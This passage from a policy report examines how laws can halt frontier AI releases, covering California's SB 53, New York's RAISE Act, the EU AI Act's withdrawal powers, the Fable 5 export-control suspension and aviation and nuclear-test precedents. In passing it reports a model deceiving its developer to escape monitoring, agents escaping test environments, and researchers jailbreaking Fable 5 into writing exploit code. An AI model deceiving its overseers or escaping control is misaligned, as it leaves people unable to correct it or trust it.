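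New guidance could reduce the uncertainty but not remove it. The Justice Department and the FTC have opened a public inquiry into their rules on collaboration between competitors, and Felstead wants them to explain when they would judge a pause under the rule of reason. Courts might find such guidance persuasive, but it would not prevent subscribers from suing. Only Congress can create a new antitrust exemption. No exemption or new guidance on pacing appears to have followed by mid-November, and the White House Accord did not change antitrust law.

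Under a broad exemption, four companies that could lawfully agree to delay dangerous models might also delay expensive improvements or set standards that only they could afford to meet. Felstead wants more legal certainty but opposes a general exemption, favouring a narrow mechanism with conditions to prevent ordinary collusion. He thinks the cleanest solution would be for Congress to require frontier developers to stop when a model crosses a specified capability threshold. Developers would then not need to promise one another anything, and none could resume early by leaving an agreement.

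## State laws that make a developer keep to its own safety policy

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on how frontier developers manage the capability thresholds they set themselves, but Congress has not required developers to stop at any threshold. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect first, on 1 January 2026. Under the Act, a large developer that breaks its own safety framework also breaks the law, although it may still change the framework.

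### What SB 53 requires

The act, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Its main duties fall on large frontier developers, which are companies that have trained or begun to train such a model and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

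California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's capability thresholds, its safeguards, and how it reviews both when deciding whether to deploy a model. It must also cover outside testing, the security of unreleased parameters, and the risks of using models internally. The developer decides what the framework says about each topic and doesn't have to promise that it will ever halt a release.

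The framework also needs to cover only catastrophic risks. The act defines these as foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Inaccurate reporting was one of OpenAI's reasons for halting GPT-6.1 Astra, but the act would require a framework to address it only if it could contribute to harm on this scale.

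A developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It doesn't have to give advance notice or obtain anyone's approval, and the act sets no standard for the justification.

Developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, and large developers may not mislead the public about whether they are following their frameworks. Both bans exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A large developer must publish a transparency report, including a summary of its risk assessments and their results, by the day it releases a new frontier model.

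In California, a developer that doesn't comply with its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious the violation is. The same limit applies to a developer that misleads the public or fails to publish a required document. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, and members of the public can't sue over such violations, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Lawmakers reduced the maximum from $10 million while considering the bill, according to a California Legislature analysis.

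### Breaking the framework or amending it

Suppose Calder, a hypothetical developer, has a framework that forbids releasing any model that gives a novice meaningful help in making a pathogen. Its new model gives that help even with every safeguard in place. Calder expects the model to earn $10 billion in its first year and wants to release it anyway.

If Calder simply releases the model, it breaches its framework and may owe up to $1 million. Its transparency report must also describe the steps it took to fulfil the framework, so Calder must either admit the breach or mislead the public and risk a second penalty. But a model that earns $10 billion a year brings in $1 million in about 53 minutes. Even the $10 million maximum in the earlier bill would have been less than nine hours' revenue for Calder. For a company that barely meets the act's $500 million revenue test, $1 million is about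 17 and a half hours' revenue.

A court order would worry Calder more. California could argue that a breach of SB 53 is also an unlawful business practice under its Unfair Competition Law, which allows judges to issue injunctions. If a judge agreed and ordered Calder to withdraw the model until the company complied with its framework, Calder could lose billions.

Calder can avoid this by amending the framework first. On 1 March its board raises the threshold and records its reasons. On 2 March it releases the model with a transparency report that accurately summarises the test results. It has until 31 March to publish the new framework and the justification. A cautious company would publish both before the release, because a court might hold it to the version still on its website. Calder has then broken no promise that SB 53 enforces, so the attorney general has no breach to penalise under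 the act.

Calder may still lose customers over the amendment, and critics can quote its reasons against it. But SB 53 does not bind the board, which can lift the halt alone and faces no penalty under the act for doing so. The act does bind Calder's staff more firmly than an internal policy would, because they can't secretly ignore the framework without exposing the company to a lawsuit.

Calder's framework would also cover its next model, because the act requires a framework that applies to a developer's frontier models generally. New managers would inherit the framework along with the power to amend it. The act defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained a frontier model or started to. A company that bought the model's parameters and only ran the model for customers might therefore fall outside the act, though one that trained it further might be covered. Calder's rivals have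 to follow only their own frameworks, so they could release an equally dangerous model if those frameworks allowed it.

### The release bans that California and New York dropped

California almost enacted a law that would have applied regardless of what was in Calder's framework. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have prohibited a developer from making a model available if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. It would also have required developers to keep the ability to shut a model down.

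OpenAI and other large technology companies opposed the bill, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them, and set up a working group to study the subject. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) quotes his emphasis on "get[ting] this right". SB 53 followed a year later and drew on the group's recommendations.

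New York made a similar retreat after its governor had signed the bill. The original RAISE Act prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if this would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but warned that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She had already agreed changes with the legislature, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments removed the ban and brought the act close to SB 53.

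The ban would have made a large difference to Calder because amending its framework would not have made the model safer. The release would still have been illegal if the risk was unreasonable, and a court would have made the final decision on whether it was. In Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, Michael Atleson, a lawyer at DLA Piper, called the duties to install safeguards and to withhold a model until those safeguards are ready "fundamentally different" from a duty to describe risks.

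Hochul's complaint about vagueness was reasonable, however. If the original RAISE Act had applied to GPT-6 Astra, New York could have argued that the remaining cyber risk was unreasonable and OpenAI could have disagreed, but the statute had no numerical threshold for either to cite. A developer would have had to guess how a judge would rule, perhaps years later, whereas under SB 53 it can consult its own safety policy.

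### What New York keeps and what auditors add

New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish and follow a framework, as in California, and all frontier developers will have to publish a transparency report by the time they release a model. The act will also require them to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days for most incidents.

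New York's main addition is a dedicated office in its Department of Financial Services, which will write rules and enforce the act. Large developers will pay for the office. They will also file disclosure statements and renew them every two years, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The department may consider further reporting or publication requirements, but it would find it harder to use that power to bring back a ban on dangerous releases, because the legislature has just removed one.

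New York also dropped a plan to require annual independent audits. Cooley attributes this to the March amendments, whereas MultiState places it in an earlier revision of the bill. Illinois became the first state to require such audits when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law takes effect in January 2027, but the duty to hire an auditor every year begins in January 2028. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* dates the duty to publish and implement a framework from the same month. It also notes that the law covers any major frontier developer whose models people in Illinois can use, which is effectively all of them worldwide.

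An Illinois auditor checks whether a developer complies with the law. If Calder had released its model in breach of its framework, an auditor could discover this from internal records that the public never sees. But only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins. The auditor's report could give the attorney general the evidence to sue, but reporting a breach can't stop a release, and an annual audit may come months after it. If Calder had amended its framework first, the auditor might have no breach to report.

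Two California bills introduced in 2025 also dealt with auditing. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and follow conduct rules. SB 813 proposed that state-approved private bodies certify AI models, and that a certificate help a developer defend itself against some injury lawsuits. As introduced, neither bill made an auditor's approval a condition of release, so a developer that failed to get a certificate under SB 813 could still have sold its model. For a company that expects lawsuits, losing this legal advantage might matter more than SB 53's penalty, since damages for a mass-casualty attack could run to billions of dollars.

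### Disputes over OpenAI's compliance

The first public test of SB 53 came five weeks after it took effect. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and treated it as High in cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks but took a precautionary approach. Its safeguards included safety training, automated monitoring and restricted access to advanced functions.

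Within days the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the release had violated SB 53. It argued that OpenAI's framework required additional safeguards at this level, in case the model itself acted deceptively or sabotaged OpenAI's work, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that its framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and it did not think GPT-5.3-Codex could. The company told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53".

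OpenAI's reading may be what it intended, but a company that writes a rule and later explains what it meant has an advantage over its critics. A court would not have to accept the explanation and could consider how a reasonable reader would understand the published words. The good-faith exception would not settle the matter either, because it protects statements about compliance rather than a failure to comply. But the Midas Project can't bring the case itself, so a court will interpret the passage only if the attorney general sues.

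A later dispute concerned missing safety evaluations for GPT-5.4 Pro. The act requires a transparency report for each new frontier model and each substantially modified version of an existing one. If a "Pro" version is the same model with more computing time for each answer, its developer can argue that one report covers both. But the extra time may allow the model to succeed at dangerous tasks that the standard version fails, and safety evaluations are meant to discover such abilities. The developer has considerable influence over whether a second report is due, since its framework must explain how it decides when a modification is substantial enough to require one.

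California has not publicly sought a penalty under SB 53 in either dispute. When it sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, the caption of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cited older, general laws and not SB 53. The complaint does accuse OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies and misleading the public about its safeguards, which is the kind of conduct SB 53 penalises. Under the older laws, the state can seek remedies that change how a company operates, while SB 53 provides for a fine.

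SB 53 may also have been poorly suited to the attack. Most incidents that developers must report under the act involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can qualify without causing such harm, but only if its behaviour shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Developers might therefore not have to report a break-in that injured nobody. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reported that OpenAI asked the state in August to extend the act. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could bypass another company's security, and to improve their own defences. These changes would address what happened at Hugging Face but would not give the state a say over releases.

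The investigation also showed how much enforcement depends on the developer's records. Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September as part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). By November his office was complaining that OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions, and that the known attacks "may just be the tip of the iceberg", the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported. OpenAI said it had engaged constructively with the office and would continue to, the Associated Press reported. If a state struggles to obtain such records even with subpoena powers, it will often be unable to tell whether a developer's test results crossed the threshold the developer had set.

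### Federal pre-emption

Congress could override all these laws through federal pre-emption, under which a valid federal law displaces conflicting state law, but it had not done so as of early December 2026. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

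President Trump's December 2025 executive order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the FTC sought comments on a proposed statement that federal regulation implicitly overrides some state AI laws. The order and the proposed statement are not statutes, and the privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the FTC can cancel a state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). SB 53 therefore remains in force unless a court or Congress decides otherwise.

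The federal government can use political pressure to stop a state law without pre-empting it. In February the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill on safety plans and incident reports for frontier developers. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate.

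The main bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in July 2026. Its original text would have barred states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. On 19 November the bill's Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, published a summary of a revised version that would instead set a "floor", leaving more protective state laws in place. The full text had not appeared by the end of the month. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, which makes a floor more likely than the original ban. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think the states may still move faster than Congress.

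The July text also included a stronger audit than Illinois requires. Under the version published by the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), a licensed outside body would assess whether a developer's framework was adequate to reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. That body could criticise Calder for raising its threshold, even if Calder fully complied with the new one.

At a panel on 1 December, Matt Schruers, the head of a technology trade group, argued that companies need consistent rules across all 50 states. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, accepted that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. But he opposed a proposed three-year limit on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). For release halts, the main question is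 whether a federal law would still let states restore a ban like the one New York dropped. A federal law that only set minimum standards might allow this, depending on who decides which state laws are more protective.

### Whether enforcement discourages strict promises

A law that enforces whatever a developer promises may lead developers to promise less. Calder promised in its framework not to release a model above its threshold. Suppose a rival promises only to "consider whether release is appropriate". If both release equally dangerous models above Calder's threshold, Calder has broken its framework and the rival probably has not. Calder's lawyers would have good reason to recommend the rival's wording. They could cite the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, in which the Midas Project could make its allegation only by pointing to a specific requirement.

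Developers can also keep their stricter promises out of the legally enforceable document. Anthropic and OpenAI already address some legal requirements in separate documents. Less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause. This is only weak evidence that the law discourages strict promises, since the company gave competition as its main reason and had already loosened the policy before the act existed.

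Defenders of SB 53 could reply that a $1 million penalty is too small to scare a company into weakening its framework. They are probably right, but then the penalty is also too small to make a company keep its promises. A better reply is that the public loses little when a developer retreats to vaguer language. If a company would promise to halt a release only when nobody could enforce the promise, outsiders had little reason to rely on it. SB 53 also requires every large developer to describe its thresholds and safeguards and to justify any material change in public, so it can't quietly abandon the subject.

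This answer doesn't remove Calder's incentive to copy its rival's wording. Legislators could remove it by setting some of the thresholds themselves, or by prohibiting dangerous releases directly, as New York first did. Calder and its rival would then face the same rule, so neither would gain by writing a weaker policy.

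## The EU AI Act and other powers to order a model off the market

California, New York and Illinois can penalise a developer for breaking its own safety framework. Under the European Union's AI Act, a regulator can also judge the model itself. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has been able to have a model restricted or withdrawn even if the developer's framework allows its release. The Commission has not yet used this power, but the US government forced a model off the market in June 2026, when an export control order led Anthropic to take Claude Fable 5 offline three days after its launch.

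### The Commission's powers, step by step

The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission can add other models based on criteria such as their capabilities or number of users. Developers of these models must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

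A case normally starts with informal talks between the developer and the European Commission's AI Office. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission calls these talks "a first tool of choice". If they don't settle the matter, the Commission can demand documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. Under *Article 91*, the request must give its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for misleading answers.

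If the answers are inadequate, or the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can require access to the model, including the source code. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an evaluation by sending the Commission a formal alert.

Article 93 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to ask a developer to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". The Commission can ask for new safeguards against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. Article 93 sets no such condition for withdrawal, which only has to be "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably still expect strong evidence, because EU law requires the Commission's measures to be proportionate.

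The Act calls this a request, but a developer that ignores it can be fined. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum at 3% of the company's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Calder, the hypothetical developer that raised its own threshold to release a dangerous model in California, had a turnover of €40 billion, it could owe €1.2 billion. Raising the threshold would not protect it in Europe, since the Commission can assess the risk for itself. But Calder expected the model to earn $10 billion in a year, so it might still decide to pay. Article 101 also mentions periodic penalty payments but sets no rate for them, so it is unclear how quickly the cost would rise if Calder kept ignoring the request.

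The Commission must give the developer reasons for a measure and normally allow at least ten working days for a reply, though it can act faster in an emergency. Before imposing a fine, it must share its preliminary findings and hear the developer. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A measure stays in force during a court challenge unless the judges suspend it.

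Under Article 93, the Commission can also make a developer's own commitments binding. If a developer offers to reduce a systemic risk during talks with the AI Office, the Commission can bind it to that offer and close the case. If the Commission did this with a pledge like Anthropic's old one to pause, the developer's board could no longer withdraw the pledge on its own.

### What the Code of Practice requires

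Developers can show they comply with the Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the EU published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter covers models with systemic risk. Each signatory decides in advance how much risk it will accept in four areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. It may go on developing, releasing or using a model only if it judges the risks acceptable.

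A signatory that finds a risk unacceptable must reduce it before going ahead. This may require withholding or restricting the model, or withdrawing or recalling it if it is already on sale. The signatory can also add safeguards, and it must then reassess the risks.

This resembles the promise that developers made in Seoul in 2024, and the company still sets its own limits. However, the Commission sees more than the public does, because a signatory must give the AI Office its full safety framework and, normally by release day, a report on the model that justifies the decision to release it. The signatory can release the model without waiting for the Commission's approval.

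OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed the Code, according to Arab 48. Meta refused in July 2025, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and the first list of signatories included no major Chinese developer. A company that hasn't signed has the same legal duties and is equally subject to Article 93, but it must find another way to show that it meets those duties.

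### The steps taken so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and describes two sets of requests. One covered security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The Commission announced the requests on 1 September. They are a preliminary step that may lead to a formal investigation (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026).

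On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the agents that had escaped from their test environments. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission also wants to know how the companies have changed their safety practices.

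By early December the Commission had not announced any evaluation under Article 92, measure under Article 93 or fine. In an open letter that Uuk describes, campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged it to use all three if necessary. The Commission may not have the staff to use these powers often. Only 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

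### How far an order would reach

A developer that halts its own model does not have to tell the Commission why. It must notify the Commission when it knows that it is developing a model with systemic risk, but that duty depends on the model's size and capabilities, and a later decision to withhold the model does not require another notification. The Code requires a report on a model only if the company releases it. The developer would have to report a serious incident, and the Commission could always ask for an explanation. But OpenAI could apparently have halted GPT-6.1 Astra without explaining the failed tests to the Commission.

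Whether the Act covers unreleased models is also disputed. Some lawyers think it applies only to models on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who said that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face. If a court rejected the official's interpretation, the Commission would have little power over a dangerous model until its developer released it.

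An order might, however, cover a model's next version. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, everything the same developer builds from one main pre-training run counts as the same model. OpenAI planned to reuse the base model of GPT-6.1 Astra. If it built GPT-6.2 Astra on that base, the Commission could treat the two as one model and apply an order against the first to the second. The guidelines do not bind judges, though, and judges might find it disproportionate to withhold a version that OpenAI had repaired. The Commission would need a new order for a model from a new pre-training run.

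An order applies to the company, so it would still bind new managers. A buyer that put the model on the EU market would have its own duties under the Act, but the Commission might have to issue it a new order. The Commission would certainly need a separate order for a rival's equally dangerous model. It could move faster the second time, since it would already know what to test for.

The Act applies to any developer that supplies the EU, wherever it is based, but its stop orders apply only within the EU. Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* reproduces the definition of "making available on the market" as supply on the Union market. OpenAI could therefore withdraw a model from France and continue selling it in Canada.

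Arab 48 notes that an open licence does not exempt a model with systemic risk from the Act. The Commission could therefore order the developer of an open-weight model to stop distributing it, but copies already downloaded would remain in use.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It gave selected cybersecurity partners the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, under the name Claude Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon then bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model and that Anthropic had refused.

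On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring a licence for any foreign national to use either model, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off everyone because it could not reliably check its users' nationality. The government therefore imposed the stop, and Anthropic extended it to Americans in order to comply. Wilful violations of American export controls can bring up to 20 years in prison, so Anthropic could hardly ignore the requirement and treat the penalty as a business expense.

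The letter relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its regulations, which let the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a licence to export something. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein believes this was the first time it had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

The department's authority to issue the order is doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that one of the rules in the letter concerns military intelligence users from certain countries, such as Russia and China, while the order covered foreigners of every nationality. The regulations also treat a "release" of technology to a foreigner as an export, but a person who types a question into Fable 5 never sees its parameters or code. The department could argue that users might copy the model's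 abilities by distillation, but its own rules do not count potential access to technology alone as a release.

The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later, which may have left the court with nothing to decide. Export control decisions are also exempt from much of the ordinary judicial review of federal agencies. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to.

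On 26 June Lutnick allowed some trusted American organisations to use Mythos 5. On 30 June, 18 days after the order, he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. He wrote that his department had evaluated the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its own account, blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. It also promised the government early access to its most capable future models for testing. Neither side published a standard that Fable 5 had failed on 12 June and met by 30 June.

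Anthropic argued that the model should never have failed. The company found that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws. It said that applying this standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions*. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models.

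The order named two Anthropic models and placed no duty on rivals, but it may have influenced one. In late June OpenAI said it was complying with a similar government request to initially limit GPT-5.6 to "a small group of trusted partners", according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). OpenAI could have refused the request, but what had just happened to Anthropic gave it good reason to think an order might follow.

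### What else the US government could use

No federal statute requires a developer to get permission before releasing an AI model to Americans. An executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 set up a voluntary 30-day government review for the most advanced models. Courts and the FTC can restrict a developer, but usually only after it has released a model.

Export controls apply only when there is a foreign user. If Anthropic could have verified users' nationality, it could have kept Fable 5 running for American citizens throughout June. The president's sanctions powers also concern foreign dealings, and the Harvard Law Review essay notes that they exempt "informational materials". The Pentagon can label a company a supply chain risk, as it did with Anthropic in March. That label affects sales to the government and its contractors but does not prohibit a public release.

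R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, and that software has none. This objection is strong for open-weight models but weaker for a model that runs only on servers the developer controls, as Anthropic showed when it disabled Fable 5 worldwide within hours.

Days before the letter arrived, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had called for the government to have power to block a model if outside assessors found its risks unacceptable. He also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Rozenshtein similarly argues that if the US government wants to halt models and let them resume, Congress should set the standards and the procedure.

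### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators already have such standards and procedures. Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a faulty sensor had activated software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down.

China's regulator grounded the aircraft on 11 March and the EU's followed the next day. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) at first said it saw no basis for a grounding. It grounded the aircraft on 13 March, after new satellite data and evidence from the crash site suggested, but did not prove, that the accidents had a common cause.

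The FAA's order barred American airlines from flying the 737 MAX 8 and 9, and barred anyone from flying them in American airspace, except on special flights without passengers. An airline that bought one second-hand could not fly it either. Boeing dismissed its chief executive in December 2019, but his successor could not lift the order. The company could not have escaped the order by renaming the aircraft, because the FAA certifies a design and must approve significant changes to it. Boeing could still build more, and did so until January 2020. Airbus, its main rival, kept selling the competing A320neo, which did not have MCAS.

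The FAA lifted the grounding on 18 November 2020, after 20 months, and set conditions for each aircraft to return to service. Airlines had to install new software that compared two sensors instead of relying on one, and that could push the nose down only once each time the sensors indicated a problem. They also had to separate some wiring, test the sensors and make a test flight without passengers. Pilots needed new training, including simulator training. For new aircraft, FAA inspectors took over the final certification that Boeing's employees had done on the agency's behalf.

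Other countries decided for themselves when the repaired 737 MAX could fly again. The EU's regulator cleared it in January 2021, but Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023, after it had returned to service in the United States. Similarly, if the Commission and an American agency both stopped a model, the developer would have to satisfy each separately.

### A licence, a defined type and an agreed test

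The FAA could stop the 737 MAX quickly because no airliner may carry passengers without its approval. Under the AI Act, a developer may release a model and keep offering it until the Commission intervenes, so the Commission has to justify stopping it while people are already using it. If developers needed a licence, they would have to persuade the regulator before earning anything from a model.

A licence must also define what it covers. An aircraft's certificate refers to an approved design, but a developer can change a model's behaviour overnight by adjusting its instructions, classifiers or training. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shared an underlying model but differed greatly in what they would do for a user. A regulator that licensed only the underlying model would miss this difference, while licensing every adjustment would require it to review changes every week.

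Testing may be the hardest part of licensing models. The FAA could check whether the new software read both sensors, but nobody has an equivalent check for whether a model will stay within its authorised scope. After the suspension, Anthropic complained that the industry had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. It proposed scoring each one on how much ability it unlocks, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily an attacker can use it and how easily people can find it. It also wants the rules for model releases "codified in strong regulation", but a licensing agency would need such tests before it could make consistent decisions.

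China comes closest to requiring a licence. Since 2023, companies there have had to complete a security assessment and register with the government before offering many public generative AI services. A Chinese technical standard published in 2024 set a pass mark of acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of test questions. But the questions mostly concern illegal content, including political content, which is easier to test for than a rare ability to help with a cyberattack. A government can therefore require permission for a release without learning much about the risks that lead frontier developers to halt one.

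Sam Altman asked the US Senate in May 2023 to create an agency that would license the most capable models. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI. His later position reflects the common objection that delay helps foreign rivals. A three-month review would have lasted longer than the 75 days between the releases of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. After less than three weeks of the Fable 5 suspension, critics argued that it gave Chinese open-weight developers time to catch up.

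Licensing could also protect large companies from smaller competitors, since a fixed cost of $20 million for tests and lawyers is trivial for OpenAI but might ruin a start-up. Legislators could reduce this problem by requiring licences only for the most expensive models, though that would exempt a small model with a dangerous speciality. An administration could also abuse licensing by indefinitely delaying the licence of a developer it dislikes, and the Fable 5 order came while Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court.

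A licence doesn't guarantee safety either. The FAA certified the 737 MAX in 2017 after leaving much of the checking to Boeing's own employees and without fully understanding how powerful MCAS had become. An AI regulator with few experts would also be tempted to rely on the developer's tests. Its licence might then make customers more confident in a model without making the model safer. But once the FAA recognised its mistake, it could ground every 737 MAX in the United States until the agency was satisfied that Boeing had fixed the design.

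## Stops between states: the nuclear test moratorium of 1958 and the US-China talks on AI

The FAA could bar the 737 MAX from US airspace but not from China's, and an order under the EU's AI Act would likewise apply only within the EU. Governments would have to agree on a halt to hold developers in several countries to it. In late 1958, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons under an informal agreement that lasted almost three years. The United States and China opened talks on AI in 2026, but they have not agreed to withhold any model.

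### How the test moratorium began

By 1958 radioactive fallout from nuclear tests had alarmed the public in many countries. That summer, Western and Soviet experts met in Geneva and concluded that a network of monitoring stations could detect most tests. President Dwight Eisenhower then offered to stop American tests for one year from the start of treaty negotiations, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. In *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, he cautioned that a suspension was not in itself disarmament and would matter only if it led to larger agreements.

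The negotiations opened on 31 October 1958, but the Soviet Union kept testing for a few more days. Eisenhower's *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958) protested these tests on 7 November. He considered the United States released from its offer to suspend testing but continued the suspension for the time being. The Soviet tests then stopped. No government had signed an agreement, and each refrained from testing because the others did.

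In August 1959 the United States extended its suspension to the end of the year, and Britain did the same. The Soviet Union announced that it would not test again until another country did. According to Time, the United States then had to let the suspension continue or risk "the propaganda loss of starting first".

Some Americans wanted to take that risk. Time reported that Nelson Rockefeller, the governor of New York, argued that the country must not fall behind and should resume testing, perhaps underground. John McCone, who ran the Atomic Energy Commission, objected to the treaty under negotiation. The US State Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament*, a catalogue of documents from the period, lists a 1959 letter in which he opposed ending any tests that could not be reliably detected.

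On 29 December 1959 Eisenhower let the American promise lapse. In *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (Eisenhower, 1959), he declared the United States "free to resume nuclear weapons testing" and promised only to announce any resumption in advance. He added that American laboratories would continue their weapons research throughout the suspension. The United States was like a developer that withholds one model while it trains the next. The United States could resume testing on its own, though it would lose some international goodwill and probably provoke Soviet tests.

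### A new president and a Soviet decision

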